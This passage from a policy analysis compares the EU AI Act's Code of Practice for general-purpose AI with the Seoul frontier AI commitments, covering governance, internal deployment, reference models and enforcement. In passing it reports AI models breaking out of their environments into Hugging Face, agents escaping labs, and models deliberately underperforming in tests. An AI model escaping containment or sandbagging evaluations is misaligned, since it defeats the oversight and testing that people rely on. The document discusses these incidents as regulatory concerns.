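| Oversight | Overseeing how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent council or board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run activities that create the risk, such as research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Supporting and monitoring that work, including by conducting risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
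| Assurance | Giving the supervisory board assurance that the company's processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors as appropriate |

The model arrangement is optional. If a company follows all of it, as appropriate for its risks, Measure 8.1 "is presumed to be fulfilled". A company that organises itself differently can still comply if it shows that its own arrangement is good enough. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies lists several parts of the arrangement as things signatories "will" do, which overstates the duty.

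This matters most for the rule that the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. Suppose the invented company also puts its head of product in charge of monitoring risk. That wouldn't break paragraph VI. Under the code, the company would lose the presumption, but the basic duty to define and allocate responsibilities doesn't expressly forbid combining the roles, so the company could try to argue that the arrangement suits its structure.

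The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 focuses on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for it. The report interprets the Measure by its wording, context and purpose, and considers two general principles of EU law: proportionality, and *effet utile*, under which courts read a rule so that it has practical effect. On this approach, a large company would find it hard to justify the combined role, since monitoring has little effect if the person doing it is also under pressure to launch the product. Proportionality would help a small company more, and the model arrangement already requires less of small and medium-sized firms. They need only one executive tasked with supporting and monitoring risk management, and the rule against also running product work doesn't clearly apply to that person.

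Even the full arrangement does not give risk staff a veto. Measure 8.1 does not rule out the structure OpenAI had in 2025, in which an internal Safety Advisory Group advised on whether safeguards were sufficient, the company's leadership could reject that advice, and a board committee could reverse the leadership's decision.

The Seoul text describes the resources for safety work only as "sufficient". Under Measure 8.2 of the EU code, management must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for risk. Computing power is a useful addition, because a safety team without enough of it can't run long or repeated tests. The code sets no minimum for these resources, which only have to be appropriate for the risks.

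### How binding is the protection for whistleblowers?

Measure 8.3 requires a signatory to promote a "healthy risk culture" and to take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. It lists seven signs of such a culture. Several concern ordinary management, such as leaders explaining the Framework to staff and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Others concern people who speak up, including an annual reminder of the company's whistleblower policy.

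The last sign is that the company doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about its models' systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe it is true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad performance reviews and a hostile work environment.

The code introduces the list as "examples of indicators" and joins the items with "and/or", so this item isn't a duty, and a company may show that its culture is healthy in other ways. But if a company fired an engineer for telling the AI Office about a dangerous model, the office could still use the dismissal as evidence that the company had failed in its duty to promote a healthy risk culture.

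The code bans retaliation against independent evaluators who test a model after its release, but it protects employees who report the same flaw less firmly, including that protection only as an example in a list.

Binding protection for employees has to come from outside the code. In a recital, signatories recognise that Measure 8.3 doesn't affect their obligations under the EU's whistleblower directive, which Article 87 of the AI Act applies to reports of infringements of the Act. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule may fall outside the directive, although the code's example would cover them. The directive also takes effect through member states' laws, so it may give little protection to an engineer employed in California.

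The Seoul commitments don't mention whistleblowers at all. The code therefore adds something here, but as guidance about what a good company looks like.

### Revising the Framework

The Seoul companies promised to explain changes to their approaches. But apart from the promise in paragraph VI to keep internal governance under review, nothing obliges them to check whether their Frameworks still work.

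Under Measure 1.3 of the code, a company assesses its Framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework or the company's adherence to it. The code's examples include a change in how the company develops models, safeguards that are becoming less effective, and serious incidents or near misses that suggest a model's risks are unacceptable.

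The incidents can involve similar models from other companies. For instance, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a competitor with a model of similar abilities might have needed to reassess its Framework. The Seoul text has no such mechanism for learning from other companies' incidents.

The company assesses whether its processes are appropriate for its models, given how it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. If it finds that it has departed from the Framework and could do so again, it must also make a plan to fix the cause.

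The code requires a changelog with every update to the Framework, and the updated Framework must still be at least "state of the art". A company bound only by the Seoul text could weaken its Framework and publish its reasons. A signatory of the code that did this might break Measure 1.3, even with a good explanation, if the new version fell behind the best methods available.

The state-of-the-art standard partly makes up for the loss of paragraph V's promise to keep investing in risk management. A company could hardly keep its Framework state of the art without spending money on it, but it could rely on other people's research and contribute none of its own.

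### How much of this were companies already doing?

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the code's third draft with what companies had already published. It goes through the draft's safety and security section Measure by Measure and collects relevant passages from safety frameworks, model cards and other documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

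One paper found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the draft's Measures. This suggests the drafters built largely on promises some companies had already made.

But five companies are fewer than half of those in the study, and a relevant passage may commit a company to much less than the matching Measure does. The study also covers what companies wrote, which isn't always what they did. The researchers say their report doesn't indicate legal compliance.

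The Future of Life Institute's comparison, from November 2025, gives a more specific picture of internal responsibility. It uses the final code and covers five companies with published frameworks:

| Company | Oversight body | Audit | Protection for staff who raise concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Security audits | Anonymous reporting and no retaliation |
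| OpenAI | Board committee | Security audits by third parties | A policy for raising concerns |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | Mentioned only as an example of a safeguard | None in the framework |
| Meta | A leadership team with unclear membership | None | None in the framework |
| xAI | None identified | None | Staff may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies |

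Oversight therefore had clear precedents at three of the five companies. Assurance, which in the code means that somebody checks the whole risk management system and reports to the board, had much weaker precedents, because the audits at Anthropic and OpenAI mainly covered security. xAI, which has signed the safety chapter, had the most left to do. This comparison relies on public documents, and the Framework a company gives to the AI Office may contain more.

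The study's count doesn't transfer exactly to the final code, because the drafters cut the third draft's 16 safety and security commitments to ten. Some requirements became easier to match with existing practice, such as outside assessment, which now covers only model evaluations. Others became harder to match, such as the rule that a company may "only proceed" if it has found the risks acceptable. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, wrote that the final version gives less detail on what a Framework should contain and puts more weight on general principles. It suggested that the Commission might be hoping companies would reach a consensus on the details.

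### Who decides what is state of the art?

The code's "state of the art" standard has to go beyond best practice, which is all that a consensus among companies would establish. If every company tested its models in the same mediocre way, those tests could count as best practice and still fall short. The standard also rises over time, because today's most advanced method becomes best practice once all providers have accepted it.

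The code requires at least the state of the art for the Framework, model evaluations, risk modelling and estimation, and the techniques used to test safeguards. For the safeguards themselves, security and internal responsibility, the Measures require only what is "appropriate" or "adequate". A company must therefore test its filter with state-of-the-art attacks, but the filter itself can be simple if it withstands them. In a recital, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" have to be state of the art too, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

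Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, point out that neither the AI Act nor the code specifies how to determine which measures qualify, or how to settle competing claims. They argue that companies' practice alone can't decide the question and that independent experts, academics and civil society should take part. They propose three criteria, which they base on EU legal precedent:

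- availability, meaning that the measure is technically feasible and not just an aspiration;
- proportionality, meaning that its effectiveness justifies its burden;
- verifiability, meaning that independent people can examine it.

The verifiability criterion would probably have the most effect. Suppose a company claims to have a secret method for detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests. The method may well be better than anything public, but the company couldn't call it state of the art until it let outsiders examine it. This might discourage companies from relying on their newest techniques, but it would also stop them from meeting the standard with claims that nobody can check.

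Eder and colleagues also want the AI Office, with help from the Commission's scientific panel, to formally assess what counts as state of the art and announce the result. Anyone could submit evidence. Formal assessments may lag behind a field that changes every few months, but even a slightly outdated public list would give the office a standard for judging a company's methods. Without one, each signatory argues for itself that its methods are state of the art.

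## Which Seoul pledges and which models does the code leave out?

The code is stricter than the Seoul commitments on most subjects that both cover, but it leaves out three pledges from the Seoul preamble and doesn't apply to every model or company that the Seoul text covers. Separate EU rules now cover one of the three pledges, on labelling AI-generated content. The largest gap in coverage is for models that companies use only internally, because the AI Act doesn't clearly apply to them.

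### Three pledges from the preamble

In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, the companies commit to provide "mechanisms that enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated". The code mentions watermarks only as one technique for logging a model's inputs and outputs after release. Such logging may help a company trace misuse, but it doesn't let viewers know that a video is AI-generated.

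The EU deals with labelling in Article 50 of the AI Act instead. Providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way, and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it. The Act's transparency rules started to apply in August 2026, as Mätzler notes, and are accompanied by a separate Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which OpenAI has also endorsed. OpenAI attaches information about a file's origin to the file and adds a watermark that can survive if that information is lost. It is extending this work from images to audio and plans to cover text.

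The labelling pledge became stronger when it moved to Article 50 of the AI Act, which is binding and covers text and ordinary AI systems as well as frontier ones. But a machine-readable mark helps people only if their app displays it, and OpenAI acknowledges that labels can be lost when content moves between platforms.

The pledge to "prioritize research on societal risks" has no such replacement. The code requires signatories to look for risks to society in their own models, which is narrower than research. A study of how years of talking to chatbots affect teenagers' friendships, for instance, might not concern any risk that counts as systemic. The nearest provision is in Measure 3.5, which lists support for independent scientific study of a model among the monitoring methods that signatories must consider but needn't use. The AI Act's duties for model providers don't include this kind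 of research either. The practical loss is hard to judge, because a company could have kept the Seoul pledge with a very small research team.

The code also leaves out the promise to use frontier AI "to help address the world's greatest challenges". In one of its recitals, signatories recognise the value of reducing biological risks without "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but that concerns preserving benefits rather than pursuing them. This omission is probably the smallest loss of the three, because almost any AI company could claim to be keeping the promise and a regulator could hardly prove otherwise.

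### Systems, modified models and older models

The Seoul commitments cover "frontier AI models and systems". A system is a model together with the software around it, such as a chatbot or an agent with access to tools. According to Samwald and colleagues, the code is relevant only to providers of models, not systems. But its signatories recognise that they should consider the software into which others may integrate a model, and its glossary treats a version with different tools as another version of the same model. The code therefore covers most of what matters when one company trains a model and builds an agent on it.

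The gap appears when a company that signed the Seoul commitments builds on another company's model. Suppose it builds a hacking agent, and the added tools make the agent as capable as the most advanced systems. The Seoul commitments apply to that agent, but the code's duties stay with the model's provider, which may not know the agent exists.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's model can become its provider, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and it concedes that few modifications may currently be this large. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power,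 yet it can make the model much more dangerous. The rule of thumb is only indicative, so the AI Office could still treat a company that did this as the provider, but the company would have a good argument against it.

The code also covers some models that the Seoul text doesn't. A model is frontier AI under the Seoul definition only while it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so it stops qualifying once others overtake it. The AI Act presumes that a model above its training threshold poses systemic risks, however old its design. A provider that contests this presumption bears the burden of proof and can't rely on the model's safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks.

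### Models that stay inside the company

Companies often use their most capable models themselves before anyone else can. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. An internal model may have access to the company's code and computing power and may help to build its successor. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 was unreleased.

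The Seoul text covers such models during development, whether or not they are sold. The code's wording covers them too. A signatory's Framework must take account of the models it is developing or using, and Measure 4.2 allows "use" of a model only if its risks are acceptable. The glossary defines use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors". The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

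The deadlines for the full assessment and the Model Report depend on when a company places a model on the market. A company that never does so needs a full assessment only if its lighter tests or a later change require one, and it may never have to send the AI Office a Model Report.

It is also uncertain whether the AI Act itself applies to internal models. Pistillo, of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, examines both sides and calls the question open.

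The case against coverage starts with Article 2 of the Act, which applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or "put them into service", including for their own use. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. The definition of such a model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to Recital 97, the duties don't apply if a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

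However, the next sentence of that recital says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of their potential effects. This most naturally means that the exception for internal processes covers only less capable models. But the word "relevant" leaves room for argument, and a recital can help to interpret a law's articles but can't override them.

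Pistillo finds another argument more persuasive. Companies rarely use a bare model internally, but connect it to tools, data and computers, which makes it part of an AI system. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. If engineers in a company's Paris office use an internal coding agent, the model inside the agent would therefore fall under the Act. Pistillo adds that excluding such models would be strange, since the Act would then cover weak internal systems but not the most capable ones.

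This argument leaves very little of the exception for purely internal processes, because nearly every internal use involves a system of some kind. The Commission's guidelines take a position in between, treating a model as placed on the market if its internal use is "essential" to supplying something to outsiders or affects the rights of people in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this. A model that answers a company's customer emails would probably count as placed on the market. It is less clear whether a model that helps design the company's next model is essential to a product that doesn't exist yet.

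A company might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly, borrowing a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than research aimed at a product. On this reading, a model trained only to study how deception arises would be exempt, but one that speeds up the development of commercial models would not. In EU data protection law, however, scientific research has a broad meaning that includes privately funded technological development. Even under that meaning, a company could hardly claim a sole research purpose for a model that also writes code for its products.

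The Commission's broad idea of a "model" narrows the gap further. Under its guidelines, everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run, which builds a model's general abilities, is the same model. If a company sells one version and keeps a more capable version from the same run for its own staff, both count as one model that is already on the market. This reasoning doesn't cover a model from a new run that the company never releases.

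The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. As the texts stand, the Act probably covers an internal model with systemic risk if the company's products depend on it or its European staff use it in a working system, but probably not if only researchers in California use it. California's Senate Bill 53 is clearer because it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. A similar sentence in the AI Act would resolve most of the argument. The AI Office is already paying attention to the subject, since a briefing it gave in November 2026 covered the automation of AI research, according to Uuk.

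### Models kept out of the EU

The AI Act's duties for model providers apply wherever a company is based (Slaughter and May, 2026), but only if it places the model on the EU market. A company can do this by selling access online, building the model into an app or uploading its weights to a public repository where people in the EU can download them. A free and open-source licence doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk.

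A company can keep a model outside the EU's rules by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", and the exclusion must also cover products that others intend to sell there. If another business builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission regards that business as the model's provider. This should discourage most businesses from doing so, because they would have to assess and secure a model they didn't train, perhaps without knowing what data went into it.

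The Seoul commitments apply wherever a company deploys a model, so it can't avoid them by keeping a model out of the EU. A signatory of the code might apply its Framework to a model it launched only in Asia, but the AI Office would have little legal basis to require this.

### The test for a similarly safe or safer model

Appendix 2 of the code reduces a signatory's duties for a model that is no riskier than one the company already understands. The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time. The company first needs a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

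- It was on the market before the code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The company knows enough about it. The code assumes this for the company's own models. For somebody else's model, it assumes this only if the company has everything a full assessment would need, including the weights.
- The company has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

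The new model must then meet three conditions when compared with the reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks must be no higher, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. There must also be no other known difference, such as in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. If the company is unsure about its measurements or the reference model, it must allow a wide enough safety margin.

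If a model passes for a given risk, the company is exempt from the outside-testing duties for that risk. If it passes for every risk, the company also does not have to provide the six-monthly updates or the public summary. The company still has to carry out the full assessment, run its own tests and justify the comparison in the Model Report.

The code is lenient with models released before July 2025, because they can serve as reference models without having gone through its assessment. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, could be Anthropic's reference model for biological risk if its safeguards made that risk acceptable, even though Anthropic treated the model as possibly past the company's threshold. A successor would then need safeguards about as good.

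This advantage will shrink with time and mostly help smaller, cheaper models, because new flagship models will outscore anything from early 2025. A more lasting weakness is that a company can change its reference model with each release. Suppose its reference model answers 52% of the laboratory questions in the invented example above correctly. Each release adds 2 percentage points, which the company considers minor, and becomes the reference for the next. After three releases the score is 58%, just under the company's 60% line, and no outsider has tested any of the three for biological risk. The company would find it much harder to call the whole 6-point gain minor. The code could prevent this by requiring a comparison with the last model that outsiders tested.

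A reference model can also lose its status, for instance because people discover a serious danger in it. The company then has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it had skipped, which is a long time if both models share the danger.

According to the European Commission, the Act itself also gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This covers models "throughout their entire lifecycle", so a 2026 upgrade to a model from early 2025 may benefit too. The same broad definition helps the AI Office reach internal versions, but here it would give companies more time. The Seoul text contains no transition period for older models.

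### Lighter duties for smaller companies

The Seoul commitments are the same for Amazon and a start-up. The code makes allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises, which under EU definitions have fewer than 250 employees, and for small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750. Both definitions also limit a company's turnover or assets.

Smaller companies may give less detail in their Model Reports, ask the AI Office for support in arranging outside testing, and meet the standard for internal responsibility with simpler arrangements, such as having one board member oversee systemic risk instead of a committee. In a recital, signatories recognise that smaller companies may be exempt from some reporting commitments. But no Measure exempts them from setting risk tiers, reporting serious incidents or holding back a model whose risks are unacceptable.

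This limit is reasonable because a model doesn't become safer when fewer people build it. The allowances may matter more if training a model with systemic risk becomes cheaper.

### Which companies signed both texts?

Nine of the sixteen original Seoul companies appear on the European Commission's list of signatories, as it stood in August 2026:

| Signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Seoul commitments and the code's safety chapter | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI |
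| Seoul commitments only | G42, Inflection AI, Meta, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |
| The code only | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |

xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Most of the thirteen companies that signed only the code probably don't have a model with systemic risk. Providers without one may sign the safety chapter anyway, but it asks nothing of them until they have such a model.

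The list is also a poor guide to which companies the law binds, because Article 55 applies whether or not a provider has signed. Meta decided against signing, according to the headline of PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, but it has the same legal duties as a signatory for any model with systemic risk that it places on the EU market. If one of the other six has no such model there, its absence from the list has no legal effect.

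A company that does have one but hasn't signed must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares these measures with the code's. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the code, and it may count this in their favour when setting a fine.

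For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that hadn't yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. The FAQ contains no equivalent promise for other companies. Signatories now have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. Companies outside it have less influence over how the Measures are interpreted.

A company that doesn't sign the code has more freedom. It hasn't promised to "only proceed" if it finds a model's risks acceptable, to send a Model Report by release day or to let independent evaluators test the model. It can argue that other methods satisfy Article 55 equally well, but if it uses a gap analysis to do so, it will have to explain each place where it does less than the code requires.

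## What happens when a company breaks each text?

A company that breaks a Seoul commitment risks little beyond bad publicity. Breaking the code could lead to a fine or an order to take the model off the market, but only if the Commission shows that the company also broke the AI Act. The Commission has been able to impose these penalties since August 2026. So far it is only known to have asked questions, although it is reportedly preparing its first formal cases.

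### Who kept the one Seoul promise with a date

The Seoul text appoints nobody to check on the companies. It contains no penalty, complaints procedure or way to remove a company from the list. Most of the promises also have no deadline, so a company that has done nothing can nearly always say it is still working on them. The exception is the promise to publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025.

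By December 2025, METR's comparison of safety policies included ten of the sixteen companies that originally made this promise. METR had found no policy from IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai. These six therefore missed the deadline by at least ten months. Some of the other ten may also have missed it, because a count made in December doesn't show when they published.

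Some of the six may have had an excuse, because the promise covers only frontier AI and each company decides whether its models qualify. A company with a less capable model could argue that the promise did not apply to it, and nobody is responsible for ruling on that argument.

The ten published policies also vary in quality. Only six of the sixteen companies had written conditions for halting both development and deployment, and some of those conditions were weak.

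The position has since worsened in one respect, because Anthropic, one of the six, dropped its unilateral promise to pause in February 2026. Whether this broke the Seoul commitments is a matter of opinion, and no one has the authority to settle it.

IBM and Mistral AI signed the code in 2025. If either has a model with systemic risk, it must give the AI Office a Framework, but it might not have to publish even a summary of it. A company could therefore comply with the code and still break the only Seoul promise with a deadline.

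### Breaking the code is not the same as breaking the law

A company that signs the code, which the European Commission and the AI Board have judged adequate, can use it to show that it obeys the AI Act. The Act's requirements stay the same, and the Commission can still find that the company has broken them.

The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text on fines, allows the Commission to fine a provider for infringing the relevant provisions of the Act or for three forms of non-cooperation, such as refusing to hand over information. It does not list breaking a code of practice as a ground for a fine.

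If the invented company from earlier sections gave the AI Office its Framework two weeks after the 19 August 2027 deadline, it would break its promise as a signatory. The Commission would struggle to fine it for lateness alone, though, because no article of the Act contains that deadline. Notifying the Commission of its model two weeks late would break the Act directly, because the Act sets that time limit.

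Now suppose the company releases a model without any outside testing for cyber offence, and neither of the code's exceptions applies. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation but doesn't mention outsiders. To fine the company, the Commission would have to get through several steps:

1. It establishes that the company didn't follow the code on this point, so the company can't rely on the code to show that its testing was good enough.
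2. It considers whether the company complied in some other adequate way, for example through unusually thorough internal tests.
3. If not, it finds that the company infringed Article 55, and did so intentionally or negligently.
4. It sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it a chance to respond.
5. It sets a fine that reflects the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

The company can then go to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

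At the second step, a signatory is probably worse off than the legal theory suggests. If it accepted outside testing as the proper standard and then skipped it, it will find it awkward to argue that the standard was unnecessary, an argument that a company that never signed can make without contradicting itself.

Signing the code can still help a company when the Commission sets a fine. Under the guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published alongside the code, following it only "may" count in a company's favour. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments made in codes into account, but doesn't specify how much they should count. A commitment that the company ignored would hardly help it.

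### The Commission's powers

Four articles of the Act give the Commission its main powers over providers of general-purpose models. It exercises them through the AI Office.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What a company risks by not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | A fine for ignoring the request, or for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer |
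| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts | A fine for refusing access |
| 93 | Request changes, such as new mitigations, or have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A fine for not complying |
| 101 | Impose fines | Not applicable |

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds EUR 500 million. A company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million, and a start-up with almost no sales up to EUR 15 million. A company can be fined just for refusing an information request, and the EU's powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

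The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, sets detailed rules for using these powers. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can ask for the weights, the source code and the systems that host the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. This access may match or exceed what the company's own employees have. The Commission may require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's evaluators do, so the company can't study their tests.

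The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the company or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but they may count against the evaluators who know the models best. METR, for example, works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a formal case, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is both an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement on first examination. This power partly makes up for the lack of a waiting period in the code, because the Commission can act on an alarming Model Report without first finishing a long investigation.

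Ordinary cases are slower. A company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the Commission's file. The Commission can reopen a closed case, for instance because the company gave misleading information or broke commitments the Commission had made binding. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). If the conduct continues or recurs, the five years start when it ends.

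### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the supervision before then as very cooperative. He takes the requests to mean that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models fall under the rules, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative in the EU and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Around the same time, the Office opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

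The Commission didn't name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. It also reported that Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some providers hadn't received a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

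That is a sensible use of a small staff, but it has a drawback. A company that ignores a formal request, or gives a misleading answer to one, risks a fine. It is much less clear that a misleading answer in an informal conversation carries the same risk.

On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Commission's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin reports that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. According to the European Commission, the panel was holding a special meeting that day on loss-of-control incidents and on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

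Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. The reports don't make clear whether the AI Office's requests to the two companies were separate from the August round.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter said the cases could open as early as December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal case, and there were no reports of a fine under these rules.

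If the cases open, they will probably depend on two legal questions. The first is whether the exemption for research and testing applies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Commission officials think the exemption stops protecting a company once an escaped agent affects people outside the lab. This is a reasonable reading, but no court has tested it.

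The second question is timing. Both companies disclosed their break-ins in July, when Article 55 already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. A company could argue that the Commission can't punish conduct that came before its power to punish. The Commission's best reply would be that the failure to assess and reduce the risk continued into August. It would have a much stronger case over anything a company did, or told the Commission, after 2 August.

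### Thirty-six people

In late July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that would use these powers had 36 staff. Slightly earlier, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Both figures may be for the same unit, counted differently. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the Office.

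The Office can also call on outsiders. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who serve two-year terms and advise on systemic risks and evaluation methods. The Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model.

If ten companies each sent the AI Office four full Model Reports a year, and each of the unit's 36 members worked 220 days, the unit would have 7,920 working days for 40 reports. That is roughly 198 days per report, which is plenty of time to read each one closely.

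Testing the models would take much more staff time. If a team of three spent 20 business days, the code's example of adequate time, on each of the four specified risks, one model would take 240 person-days. The unit could therefore check every company's reasoning or repeat the tests for some of the models, but not both. It also has to handle incidents, write guidance and prepare cases against companies with far larger legal budgets.

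### Does a precise duty bind if few people enforce it?

The code is much more exact than the Seoul text, but details such as a five-day deadline or a 20-day testing period may lead readers to assume that a company will suffer for ignoring them. The Commission can't fine a company for breaking the code, has few staff to notice breaches, and has so far focused publicly on incidents that were already in the news. On this view, many Measures will never be enforced, and a company will learn which ones it can neglect.

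Fines alone may not change that. Suppose the invented company has a turnover of EUR 2 billion and could gain EUR 50 million by skipping outside tests and launching a month early. Its maximum fine is EUR 60 million. Even if any fine were the maximum, the company would still gain on average unless the chance of being fined was above 83% (50 ÷ 60). A realistic fine would be lower, because the Commission has to keep it proportionate.

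The Commission's power to take a model off the market makes the gamble worse for the company. If a quarter of the company's sales are in the EU, a three-month withdrawal would cost it EUR 125 million in sales. Its total loss would be up to EUR 185 million, and the gamble would no longer pay once the chance of being caught reached 27% (50 ÷ 185). This slightly overstates the loss, since the company would save some costs during the withdrawal, but the power to withdraw a model is clearly the stronger deterrent. The Commission will also be most reluctant to use it, because European businesses would lose the model too.

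The best reply to the sceptics is that the code's exactness makes a small regulator more effective. Under a vague duty, the AI Office would have to work out what a company should have done before checking whether the company had done it. A signatory to the code has already agreed to name the people responsible, keep records of its decisions and write down each time it departs from its Framework. One official can request those records in an afternoon. If the records don't exist or the company invents them, it faces a fine for its response to the request, regardless of what Article 55 requires. The small number of companies also helps, since 36 people for ten companies is between three and four each.

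This reply works much better for some duties than others. The Office can easily prove that a company never sent a Model Report, gave outside testers no access or kept no record of a decision. It would struggle to prove that a company's safety margin was too small or its top risk tier too high, because the code leaves those to the company and the Office has no benchmark for judging them. The code probably binds companies fairly tightly on risk management procedures and more loosely on how much risk they may take.

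The sceptics also have to account for the fact that, without a regulator, at least six of sixteen companies missed the only dated promise in the Seoul text, which was to publish a single document. A company that ignored the equivalent duty in the code would at least receive a regulator's letter that it could not safely leave unanswered.
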